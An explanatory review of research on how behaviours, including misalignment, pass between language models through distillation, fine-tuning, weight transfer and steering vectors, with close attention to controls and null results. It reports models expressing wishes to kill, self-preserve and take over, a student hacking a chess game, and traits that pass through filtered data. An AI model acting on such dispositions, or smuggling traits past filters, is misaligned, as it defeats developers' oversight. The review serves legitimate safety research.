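# Measuring whether alignment or behaviour transfers between language models

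## What it means for behaviour to transfer between models

Behaviour transfer is the passing of a behaviour from one language model to another. The behaviour may be wanted, such as refusing to help with a crime, or unwanted, such as being willing to give dangerous advice. Much of the research uses trivial preferences, such as a liking for owls or bears, because they are harmless and easy to count. Transfer matters because developers rarely build a model from scratch. They train small models on the answers of large ones, reuse old training data for new releases, and merge the weights of different versions. Any of these practices could transfer a behaviour that nobody checked for. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, and much of their disagreement is about how to measure it.

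### Basic terms

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, a developer starts with random weights and adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to turn a base model into a chat assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Many experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights.

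Two models have a shared origin if they descend from the same initial weights or the same pretrained checkpoint (a saved state of the weights). Models in the same family (one developer's line, such as Qwen, Llama or Gemma) do not necessarily have a shared origin, because a developer may pretrain different sizes or versions separately.

Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. A seed is the number that fixes this randomness, and repeating a run with several seeds shows how much the result varies by chance.

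These experiments produce thousands of free-text replies, too many for people to read, so researchers usually have another language model, called the judge, score them. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate replies for "evilness" from 0 to 100, then rated 200 of them by hand. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.6, which is decent agreement, but any single score could still be far off. If the judge's scores are too high or too low by the same amount for every model, the error mostly cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's, but it doesn't cancel if the scores are affected by a writing style that only one of the models has.

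### How a behaviour is said to pass

The source model is the model a behaviour comes from, and the receiving model is the one in which researchers look for it. Researchers have described several ways a behaviour can pass from one to the other.

The most studied form of transfer is distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out every sequence that broke a strict format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same initial model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often, although the fine-tuning data contained only numbers. This is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data with no evident connection to it.

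Developers also distil behaviour on purpose. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a method for teaching a student model to refuse harmful requests, using a teacher that also refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student did not pick up this excessive caution. A student can evidently learn only some of its teacher's behaviours, so it matters which ones a researcher scores.

A second practice is to fine-tune several models on the same dataset. This stretches the word "transfer", since the dataset is what moves between models, and the claim is that it has the same effect on each. The standard example is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model expressed a willingness to kill people, a wish to preserve itself and ambitions to take over the world. A model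 that they fine-tuned on secure code did not. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions selected after the fact and 6% on 48 that the team had fixed in advance. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, adds that the effect largely disappears when the dataset presents the insecure code as serving a benign purpose.

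Schreiber and Goldstein then tried the recipe on 12 open models. They had each one complete neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun. But only two of the 12 models, both above 200 billion parameters, showed the effect with both seeds tried, and three more showed it with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the insecure and secure versions was 0.99 on a ten-point scale with one seed, which could have been chance, and 2.06 with the other, which was too large to plausibly be chance, so the finding from a single run would have depended on the seed. Li and colleagues also found that changing only the format of such datasets, for example from advice to code,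 reduced misalignment by about half on average.

Behaviour can also be transferred more directly, by changing the receiving model's weights without training it. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned version 3.0 of a model and has pretrained version 3.1. The developer can subtract the weights of base 3.0 from those of fine-tuned 3.0 to get the change that fine-tuning made, then add that change to base 3.1. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, did this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Base Llama 3.1's score on an instruction-following test rose from 36.4 to 83.3, slightly above the 80.5 of Meta's own fine-tuned Llama 3.1. The method needs models with similar weights. In a trial with checkpoints from a single pretraining run of OLMo 2, one late checkpoint scored 64.5 on school mathematics. Adding the fine-tuning change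 from the nearest checkpoint raised this to 72.9, and adding the change from a much earlier checkpoint cut it to 27.5.

Refusal can also transfer through weights. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes hybrid models that contain blocks of weights from a safety-trained model. Transplanting the MLP layers, one of the two main component types in these networks, produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three sets of 30 malicious prompts. In one of the two model families, the transplant also transferred refusal of harmless requests.

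Other researchers transfer a direction instead of weights. As a model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction, and pushing the model's activations along it makes refusal more likely. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) used 50 pairs of requests to find such a direction in each of several models, then wrote it permanently into the same model's weights. Yi-6B-Chat's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while its compliance with harmless ones fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. This method strengthens a behaviour within one model, whereas *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) transfers it between models, by taking the direction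 from an original model and writing it into a fine-tuned descendant that has lost some of its tendency to refuse. Syed transferred directions for emergent misalignment between model families by fitting a linear map between the activations of two models, and counted how often code appeared in answers to 115 questions that were not about coding. Subtracting a direction mapped from Gemma cut the count in a misaligned Qwen model from 70 to 27.

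Finally, a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may have to oversee systems more capable than themselves, and a small model overseeing a large one is a stand-in for that situation. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) gives an example using Pythia models. The student wrote text, a teacher with an implanted preference for bears supplied probabilities for each next token, and the student was trained to match them more closely. A teacher with 160 million parameters passed its preference to every larger Pythia student up to 2.8 billion parameters. When the larger models were the teachers, the small model acquired little of the preference from any of them.

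### Transfer as a counterfactual

All these routes involve doing something to the receiving model, and doing almost anything to a model changes how it behaves. Transfer therefore has to mean the part of the change that the source model's behaviour caused:

*transfer = behaviour after the procedure − behaviour after the same procedure without the trait*

The second term comes from a matched control, a copy of the receiving model that goes through everything except the trait. A before-and-after comparison subtracts the score of the untouched model instead, so what it measures is

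*before-and-after change = transfer + effect of the procedure itself*

The extra term can be positive or negative. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that allow it to be separated from transfer, although the study measured capability, not behaviour. The teacher was a small Qwen model with extra training in programming. The researchers gave it thousands of prompts unrelated to code, had it choose between two ordinary words each time, and trained a student on the choices. They trained a control student on the same prompts, but with the teacher's choices shuffled among them. On a programming test, the untouched model scored 43.29%, the control 46.19% and the student 51.22%. The student therefore scored 7.93 points higher than the untouched model, but 2.90 of those points came from training on word choices that no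 longer matched their prompts, which leaves 5.03 points of transfer.

On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the error is in the opposite direction. The untouched model scored 64.84%, the control 63.93% and the student 66.82%, so the student gained about 2 points over the untouched model, but the transfer, measured against the control, was 2.9 points. The control scored below the untouched model on six of the seven tests that Zhang and colleagues report, all but programming, though in one case only slightly. Comparing the student only with the untouched model would therefore overestimate the transfer of programming skill and underestimate transfer on the other six tests.

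When the behaviour being measured is safety, the training procedure itself can have a larger effect than the teacher. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled small chat models from larger, safety-trained models of the same families, using harmless instructions. The Llama student's rate of compliance with harmful requests on one benchmark, HarmBench, rose from 12.18% to 39.75%. The Gemma student's rate on another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, rose from 16.04% to 51.36% after distillation, and to 53.18% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data without a teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning is an imperfect control because it also changes the training objective, but since the rise was just as large without a teacher, it is hard to conclude from such increases that the teacher passed on a hidden willingness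 to do harm. Schreiber and Goldstein subtract the secure-code model from the insecure-code model for the same reason, since training on secure code also does some damage.

The measurement also has to stay fixed, including the prompt template around the request. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes a Gemma student that refused 10% of harmless requests under one template, while its teacher refused 32%. Under a modified template, the student refused 19.5% and the teacher 12%. A student that learned to copy its teacher perfectly would refuse more harmless requests than before under the first template and fewer under the second.

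König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) come close to the ideal comparison in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened a model's tendency to refuse and had the weakened and original versions answer the same harmless prompts. They kept only the prompts for which both gave usable answers, and trained separate students on each version's answers. Students of a strongly weakened teacher complied with harmful requests more often than the control student. Since the prompts and training settings were identical, the difference between the teachers is the obvious cause.

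Not every experiment leaves out the trait in this way. *A balloon effect* (2026), for example, measures transfer as the difference between two students whose teachers have opposite preferences. Neither student is neutral, so the figure is not comparable with one that König and colleagues would report. Sometimes a before-and-after comparison is good enough. Lin and colleagues more than doubled a score by adding another model's weight changes. An arbitrary change of the same size could not plausibly have done this, but most reported effects are far smaller.

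### Where researchers disagree

Cloud and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning works only when teacher and student share a base model. If they are right, a developer could block hidden traits by choosing a teacher with a different base model. Tang and colleagues found transfer between models that differed in initial weights, pretraining text, size and architecture, and they argue that a shared base model is unnecessary. Much of the apparent transfer may also be produced by the evaluation. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect shrinks or vanishes when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differs between training and testing. There is similar reason to doubt Syed's cross-family result, because random directions of the same size suppressed the misbehaviour about as well as directions from another model.

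These positions conflict less than they appear to, because their holders often measure different things. Cloud and colleagues asked whether a trait passes reliably between two given models, while Tang and colleagues, in their experiments with number sequences, asked whether it passes at all under some combination of training settings. Comparing such claims requires knowing which number each study reports, what baseline it subtracts, whether an irrelevant intervention of equal size would have had the same effect, and how many pairs of models support the general claim. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows why the number of pairs matters, since it reproduced the effect in open models but found it nearly absent in one of the three it covered.

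## The view that hidden traits pass only between models of shared origin

Cloud and colleagues argue that if a trait can pass through unrelated data, filtering the data may not stop it, and a developer has to ask where the two models came from. They base this on an experiment with number sequences, its failure when the student had a different base model from the teacher, and a theorem about models that start from the same weights.

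### The number experiment

In their owl experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt to give the teacher its preference, though fine-tuning also works. The teacher continued short lists of numbers with replies such as 285, 574, 384. The researchers trained the student on the filtered replies, without the owl prompt, and then asked for its favourite animal in many phrasings, such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word."

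Control students went through the same training, but on numbers that the original model wrote with no system prompt, so only the preference was missing. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about the study, students of a GPT-4.1 teacher named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, against 12% for the control students. Transfer was therefore more than 48 points, far too much to attribute to the fine-tuning itself.

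Harmful behaviour passed in the same way. The researchers had a misaligned teacher write number sequences and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but a student trained on the remaining data still produced harmful answers. In a more realistic version, a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that looked aligned and reached the correct answer. Students trained on this reasoning became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

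Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that she suspected the filter had left meaningful references to the trait in the data. Numbers can have meanings (a reader might associate 9 with a cat's nine lives). Cloud and colleagues had language models search the data for the trait and also read many examples themselves, and neither method reliably found it. This offers some reassurance, but a pattern could escape both searches. A better test is to train a model of different origin on the same numbers. If the numbers referred to owls in a way that anyone who knows English could recognise, that model should pick up the reference too.

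### Changing the base model

A GPT-4.1 nano student trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher picked up the teacher's preference, but a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did not. One reader of the announcement suggested that this was because the two models tokenize numbers differently. Qwen2.5 splits them into single digits, while the OpenAI model probably treats any number up to 999 as one token. Cloud and colleagues replied that traits also did not pass between GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which all use the same tokenizer. A shared developer and product line were evidently not enough for traits to transfer.

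GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass traits to each other. Cloud and colleagues think the likely reason is that OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. If so, this exception is strong evidence for their view that traits pass only between models of shared origin, but if the two models had different origins, it is a counterexample.

The published wording of the claim varies. The summary at the top of the July 2025 announcement says the effect occurs "only" when teacher and student share a base model. A figure caption in the same announcement says, more weakly, that students with other base models do not "reliably" show it, and the closing summary says only that the base models must be "similar". The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, and its abstract requires "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models",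 a condition that two models with different weights could in principle meet. The press release says "mainly" instead of "only".

Cloud was firmer in an interview with IBM's magazine. He said that the effect only occurs when both models derive from the same base model, and that developers therefore need to worry about it in a limited number of settings. The resulting article, Brodsky's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, also describes the condition, mistakenly, as a shared "architecture". An architecture is the layout of a network. Two models can have identical layouts but start from different random weights, and the theorem depends on the weights.

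### What the theorem proves

Let θ₀ be the initial weights that teacher and student share. The teacher takes one small gradient step to reduce some loss *L*, for example its error in predicting the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl":

*θ_T = θ₀ + ε d*, where *d = −∇L(θ₀)*

Now choose any inputs at all, such as requests for numbers. Let *J* be the matrix that records how much each output on those inputs changes when each weight changes, measured at θ₀. For a small step, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about *ε J d*. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one small step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step is

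*s = η ε Jᵀ J d*

and its component in the teacher's direction has the sign of

*s · d = η ε ‖J d‖² ≥ 0*

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves towards it. Since *d* is the direction that reduces *L*, this movement also makes the student slightly better at predicting the owl sentence, although it has trained only on numbers. The student does not move towards the teacher if *J d = 0*, meaning that the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student sees. One of the researchers called this case contrived and did not expect it in practice.

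Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They gave the teacher network extra outputs that did not correspond to any digit, then trained a student to match only those outputs on images that were not digits. The student still learned to recognise digits.

As the researchers pointed out, the theorem assumes single gradient steps, a student that trains on the teacher's exact outputs instead of samples from them, and no filtering, and the language-model experiments break all of these assumptions. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) likewise treats the theorem as a local result, because once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point, nothing guarantees that the student's later steps still point towards it. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested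 this in the digit network and found that the gradient alignment stayed weakly positive throughout training and helped cause the student to acquire the trait. This result is encouraging, but a digit classifier is much simpler than a language model.

The theorem also puts no useful minimum on the size of the effect. One reader complained that "not away from the teacher" is a weak prediction, and that nobody would have guessed the owl result from it. A member of the team replied that ruling out half the possible outcomes is still informative, but agreed that they would not have predicted their results from the theorem alone.

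The theorem gives a sufficient condition for transfer, not a necessary one. Suppose the student starts from different weights, with its own response matrix *K*. It now trains to close a gap that includes every earlier difference between the two models as well as the trait. The trait's contribution to its step is proportional to *Kᵀ J d*. Since *K* and *J* differ, the inner product of this contribution with *d* no longer reduces to a square and can have either sign. If the models differ in size, the inner product isn't defined. The proof therefore fails for such pairs, but that does not show that transfer between them is impossible. Two models trained on similar text might respond to some inputs in similar ways, which could be enough for a trait to pass. The claim that traits pass only between models of shared origin therefore has to rest on experiments.

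*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that hidden traits can pass only between models of shared origin. It treats the teacher as essentially a random network, which turns a preference into an arbitrary shift in the numbers it writes. A student can recover the preference from those numbers only if it contains the same arbitrary mapping. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers within replies destroyed the transfer in earlier experiments. However, when Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred, 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer survived in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

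### What the student learns

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed explanation of the restriction in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, like the refusal directions described earlier. Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that training on the teacher's numbers installs a similar vector in the student.

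They computed a teacher vector by subtracting the model's average activations under a neutral prompt from those under the cat prompt. They computed a student vector from the average change that fine-tuning made. The two vectors became closely aligned during training, while the similarity stayed at about 0.1 for control students trained on neutral numbers. To test whether the teacher vector caused the transfer, they removed it from the teacher while the teacher wrote its numbers, with the cat prompt still in place. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they dropped the prompt and added only the teacher vector, students acquired the preference. Undoing the change along the student vector removed more than half of the student's preference.

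On this account, some traits should also fail to transfer even between identical models, because their vectors are too weak to change behaviour. Blank and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with preferences for 16 animals. They found a correlation of 0.75 between how well an animal's vector worked when added directly and how often the student named that animal. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and those preferences did not transfer.

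On this account, a shared origin matters because a steering vector that makes a model talk about cats also changes its unrelated choices, such as which digits come next, in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the talk about cats but leaves the changed digits. A copy of the same model can reproduce those digits by learning the same vector, which then makes it like cats. Another model represents cats differently, so the vector that best fits the digits will probably have nothing to do with cats. In support of this, the researchers found that adding Qwen's own vectors helped Qwen predict number sequences from a Qwen teacher, while adding OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting them. The explanation requires similar internal representations, not identical initial weights, so it could also cover the "behaviourally matched" models of the *Nature* abstract.

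Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the account is incomplete. Removing the student's vector does not remove the whole effect, and Gemma showed much weaker subliminal learning than Qwen. The account also fails in the digit network, where students normally reach more than 50% accuracy but a student that could learn only added vectors stayed near the 10% expected from guessing.

The theorem concerns plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues could not get language models to acquire a preference that way. They needed an adaptive optimiser, which scales the step separately for each weight. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with plain gradient descent in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, so an adaptive optimiser is not always required. The theorem and the steering-vector account are separate explanations for the same restriction, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence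 for the other.

### Passing on a skill

Preferences are easy to bring out with a prompt, so they might be unusually easy to transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a skill would transfer instead. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count how often a letter occurs in a list of 11 to 13 words, which raised its accuracy to 97.6%. This teacher then answered ordinary instructions. The researchers discarded anything related to counting or spelling and trained students on the remaining 11,000 answers. They trained control students on the original Qwen model's answers to the same prompts.

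| Student | Untouched | Control | Student of the counting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 27.3% | 26.6% | 44.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 9.8% | 9.3% | 9.5% |

The Qwen student gained 17.5 points over its control. When the researchers restricted LoRA to the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%. Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, gained nothing, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

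Dubiński and colleagues transferred more unusual behaviours between copies of the same model. They steered a Qwen teacher to cheat at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking, then trained students to match its next-token probabilities on number sequences. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untouched model. Other students, trained on numbers from models steered with random vectors of the same strength, tried to hack in at most 7.3% of games. This is a good specificity control because it shows that steering the teacher in a random direction does not produce a cheating student. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its numbers answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names.

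These results strengthen the case that a great deal can pass between models of shared origin, but they also count against the idea that a single steering vector explains all of it. Dubiński and colleagues optimised a vector directly for letter counting and reached 48.8%, below the best student's 59.8%. On lists where the answer was between 11 and 15, higher than any count in the teacher's training, the vector scored 0% and that student scored 11.1%.

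### How much the null results could have missed

A finding of no transfer rules out only effects large enough for the experiment to detect. Cloud and colleagues used at least five runs for each pair of models, each with a different animal, and tested whether the average effect differed from zero. If one animal rose by 20 points in five runs and the other four did not move, the average would be 4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 points either way, so the pair would count as showing no transfer. This pattern is plausible, because several animals failed to transfer even between identical Qwen models.

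Transfer also depends heavily on training settings. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students with the same base model as their teacher on the same 25,800 number sequences. A student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, and 87% of the time after training with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. A null result between different base models at one setting therefore isn't strong evidence that transfer would fail at every setting. Feng and colleagues report weak transfer across base models. They also warn that the usual test, asking for a favourite animal in one word, can miss transfer, because many students answered "Qwen" but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

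The Nemotron result is less decisive than it looks. The measured difference between student and control was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points from the random choice of 3,300 test questions, so the result excludes a gain much above 1.6 points. But a model that always gave the same number would score 9.1%, because each count from 0 to 10 was the right answer equally often. Nemotron started at 9.8% and so had almost no skill to build on, whereas Qwen started at 27.3%.

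Another experiment in *Beyond Owls* suggests that a student with no initial skill at a task can fail to learn it from sampled text even when it shares the teacher's origin. The researchers taught a Qwen teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. Before this training, the model almost never produced an answer in the right format. A Qwen student trained on the teacher's sampled text learned the format, but its predictions were no better than always guessing the average. It learned part of the task only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues do not report a run with a Nemotron student and a Nemotron teacher, which would show whether the Nemotron student failed because its origin differed from the teacher's or because it was a poor student.

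Blank and colleagues' null results between Qwen and OLMo have narrow intervals, but the intervals cover only chance in the sampled answers, not differences between training runs. Those differences can be large. Over six seeds in which both teacher and student were Qwen models, the 95% interval for the average rate of naming cats ran from 49.0% to 86.4%.

Among the students that beat every control in Tang and colleagues' study, the median gain was 35.3 points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when the two differed in initial weights and in the order of their pretraining data. The existing null results are good evidence that number sequences do not routinely carry effects of tens of points between unrelated models, but they are weak evidence against effects of one point, or against rare combinations of models and settings that produce larger effects. It is therefore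 easier to defend the claim that hidden traits pass mainly between models of shared origin than the claim that they pass only between such models.

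## The view that behaviour also passes between model families

A single well-controlled case of transfer between unrelated models would refute the claim that hidden traits pass only between models of shared origin. Tang and colleagues looked for such cases by changing, one at a time, what a teacher and student normally share: initial weights, the order of the pretraining text, the text itself, size and architecture. They found transfer in every condition. Most of the effects were small, and the way they counted them makes the results easy to overinterpret.

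### Separating what two models share

Two copies of one model share everything, so comparing them with two unrelated models can't show which shared property matters. Tang and colleagues therefore used small base models whose pretraining is public. Most were versions of Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. Some versions have the same initial random weights but were trained on the pretraining text in a different order, some have different initial weights but the same order, and some differ in both. The team also used a set of OLMo models, with about a billion parameters, from the Allen Institute for AI to vary the pretraining text itself.

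Three public versions of Pythia-160M were labelled as having different initial weights, but when the researchers compared the saved checkpoints, they found that the weights after the first training step exactly matched the original model's. They had to pretrain new versions with different initial weights. They also retrained the original model with the same initial weights and data order. Transfer between this rerun and the original was only about as strong as between models that share initial weights but were trained on the data in a different order. Repeating a model's training setup can therefore fail to produce an equivalent model for measuring transfer.

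Base models don't answer questions, so the researchers gave them 50 unfinished sentences, such as "The animal I admire most is the", and averaged the probability they assigned to the target animal as the next word. This is much more sensitive than counting sampled answers, because a rise from 0.5% to 1% would be easy to miss in a few hundred replies.

For most pairs of models, the team fine-tuned ten teachers to prefer an animal and had each write number sequences. They then trained a student on 10,000 of each teacher's sequences under each of 30 to 56 combinations of training settings, so a single pair could produce several hundred students per animal. For the matched controls, the teacher's base model wrote numbers without any preference training, and a control student trained on those numbers under each combination of settings. When an OLMo teacher taught a Pythia student, for example,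 the control student also trained on numbers from OLMo, so any effect of learning from a different model's numbers should cancel when the two students are compared.

The students' data differed from the controls' in length as well as in preference, because preference training also taught the teachers to stop early. The median dog teacher wrote about two numbers per sequence, while the untouched Pythia model wrote about 13, of which the researchers kept at most ten. Length is unlikely to explain the results, because the experiment described earlier with randomly drawn numbers kept the base model's sequence lengths, and much of the same-model transfer in Pythia survived. There is also some evidence that the effect is specific to dogs. In the two comparisons between different Pythia versions where transfer was large enough to check, the probability of "dog" rose by 4.2 and 3.3 points, and no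 other animal's rose by more than 0.1. The evidence would be stronger if numbers from a cat-loving teacher left the same student's liking for dogs unchanged, since dogs were among the two most likely animals in all these models before training.

### Counting the students that beat every control

If transfer happens only under some combinations of settings, an average over all of them could hide it. Tang and colleagues therefore used a test that looks at the highest scores. For each pair of models and each animal, let *C* be the highest score that any control student reached under any settings. Then count the exceedances, which are the treated students that scored higher:

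*E = number of treated students with a score above C*

This threshold is demanding, because a student has to beat the luckiest control as well as its own. But each combination of settings usually has ten treated students and only one control, so some treated students will pass by chance. The researchers used a permutation test to estimate how many. If the teacher's preference had no effect, any of the eleven students could equally well have been the control. The researchers therefore picked one of the eleven at random to label as the control, did this for every combination, and recalculated *C* and *E*. They repeated this 20,000 times to get the range of counts to expect from chance alone.

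When the Pythia teacher and student differed in both initial weights and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 students beat every control. The count was no higher than 586 in 95% of the reshuffles and never reached 5,010. The table below shows the results for all ten conditions. Its last two columns give the gains, in percentage points, of only the students that beat every control, measured against their own matched controls.

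| Teacher and student | Students | Beat every control | 95th percentile by chance | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 6,000 | 5,806 (97%) | 258 | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: same weights, different data order | 12,120 | 5,730 (47%) | 383 | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different weights, same data order | 6,000 | 957 (16%) | 264 | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: different weights and data order | 26,879 | 5,010 (19%) | 586 | 0.8 | 61.1 |
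| OLMo: same model | 1,050 | 907 (86%) | 62 | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: same weights, different text | 2,100 | 785 (37%) | 101 | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo: different weights, same text | 1,050 | 501 (48%) | 61 | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: different weights and text | 2,100 | 767 (37%) | 101 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 9,600 | 1,703 (18%) | 401 | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 5,520 | 774 (14%) | 229 | 2.5 | 18.9 |

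("Weights" here means the initial weights. The Pythia rows pool dogs, cats, lions and pigs, the OLMo rows use elephants, and the last two rows use dogs.)

Every count is far above chance. If "only" means that transfer never happens between models of different origin, the claim is false for these models. The researchers also found that preferences for trees and colours transferred between different models, so the effect isn't limited to animals.

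Transfer between unrelated models is usually tiny. In the fourth row, 19% of students beat every control. Half of those gained 0.8 points or less, and only 5% of them gained more than 9.4 points, which is fewer than one in a hundred of all the students trained. One student gained 61.1 points, but a developer who trained a single student under one set of settings would be very unlikely to see a gain close to that.

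The medians in the table overstate the typical result because they include only students that beat every control. This hardly affects same-model pairs, where 97% of students are included, but for unrelated pairs the median describes roughly the best fifth. Comparing 35.3 with 0.8 therefore understates the gap between typical runs.

The medians can also rank conditions wrongly. Over all runs, Pythia models that shared only data order had almost the same average gain as models that shared neither data order nor initial weights, and if anything their average was 0.2 points lower. Yet the medians in the table are 1.9 points with a shared data order and 0.8 without it. This difference comes largely from the mix of animals. Preferences for dogs transferred more strongly than the others, and dog students make up 52% of the exceedances with a shared data order but 19% without it. Among dog students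 alone, the median was 3.3 points with a shared data order and 5.6 without it.

Averages over all runs show more reliably which similarities between teacher and student matter. In Pythia, students whose teacher was built from the same model gained 34 points more than students whose teacher differed in initial weights and data order. Sharing initial weights but not data order added only about 2 points over sharing neither, though it added about 7 for dogs. In OLMo, sharing initial weights made no detectable difference, but sharing the finished model added 8 to 9 points.

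These results help clarify what "shared origin" should mean. In the language-model experiments, the starting point in Cloud and colleagues' theorem is the pretrained checkpoint from which both models are fine-tuned. The theorem doesn't apply to two models that began pretraining with the same random weights but were then trained on different text, because they no longer share that starting point. Transfer drops sharply when models share only their initial weights, as one would expect if what matters is the finished checkpoint. The averages therefore fit the weaker claim, that hidden traits pass mainly between models of shared origin, even though the exceedances refute the stronger one.

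The small effects are worth taking seriously for two reasons. Before training, the 160-million-parameter versions of these models gave their target animals a probability of only 0.11% to 1.24%, so an extra 0.8 percentage points can more than double it. Small effects could also build up if developers train each new model on the outputs of the previous one, though Tang and colleagues did not test that.

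The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after unusually long training, which made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. The control students deteriorated similarly without acquiring the preference, so the damage did not cause the transfer. However, a developer would probably notice the damage and discard such a model. OLMo students deteriorated very little, and the largest gain between different OLMo models was 14.1 points.

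### Swapping teacher and student

A test in one direction can miss transfer that occurs in the other. A preference transferred from an OLMo model pretrained on the DCLM text collection to one pretrained on another collection, Dolma, but the researchers found no significant transfer in the reverse direction. Similarly, a preference transferred strongly from one of the retrained versions of Pythia-160M to the original model, with little transfer the other way. If Cloud and colleagues happened to choose a poor teacher or student for a cross-model test, their null result would be weak evidence about transfer with the roles reversed.

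When Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M had different data orders, transfer from the smaller model to the larger one was more common but produced smaller gains when it occurred. With Pythia-160M as the teacher, 20% of students beat every control, and the median gain among those students was 1.4 points. With Pythia-410M as the teacher, 11% beat every control, with a median gain of 4.0 points. Averaged over all students, including those that shared a data order with their teacher, the gains in percentage points did not differ significantly between the two directions.

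Tang and colleagues suggest that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one develop separately. They saved models at many stages of pretraining, used each stage as teacher and student for every other stage, and found that a simple product described the results well:

*transfer from t to s ≈ a_t × b_s*

Here *a_t* measures how well checkpoint *t* teaches and *b_s* measures how well checkpoint *s* learns. Suppose checkpoint A has a teaching score of 3 and a learning score of 1, while B has the reverse. Transfer from A to B is then 9, from B to A it is 1, and from either checkpoint to itself it is 3. A model could therefore affect a different model more than it affects its own copy. The formula accounted for 85% to 97% of the variation in 13 sets of Pythia checkpoints. It also worked in three of four OLMo runs but fitted the fourth poorly.

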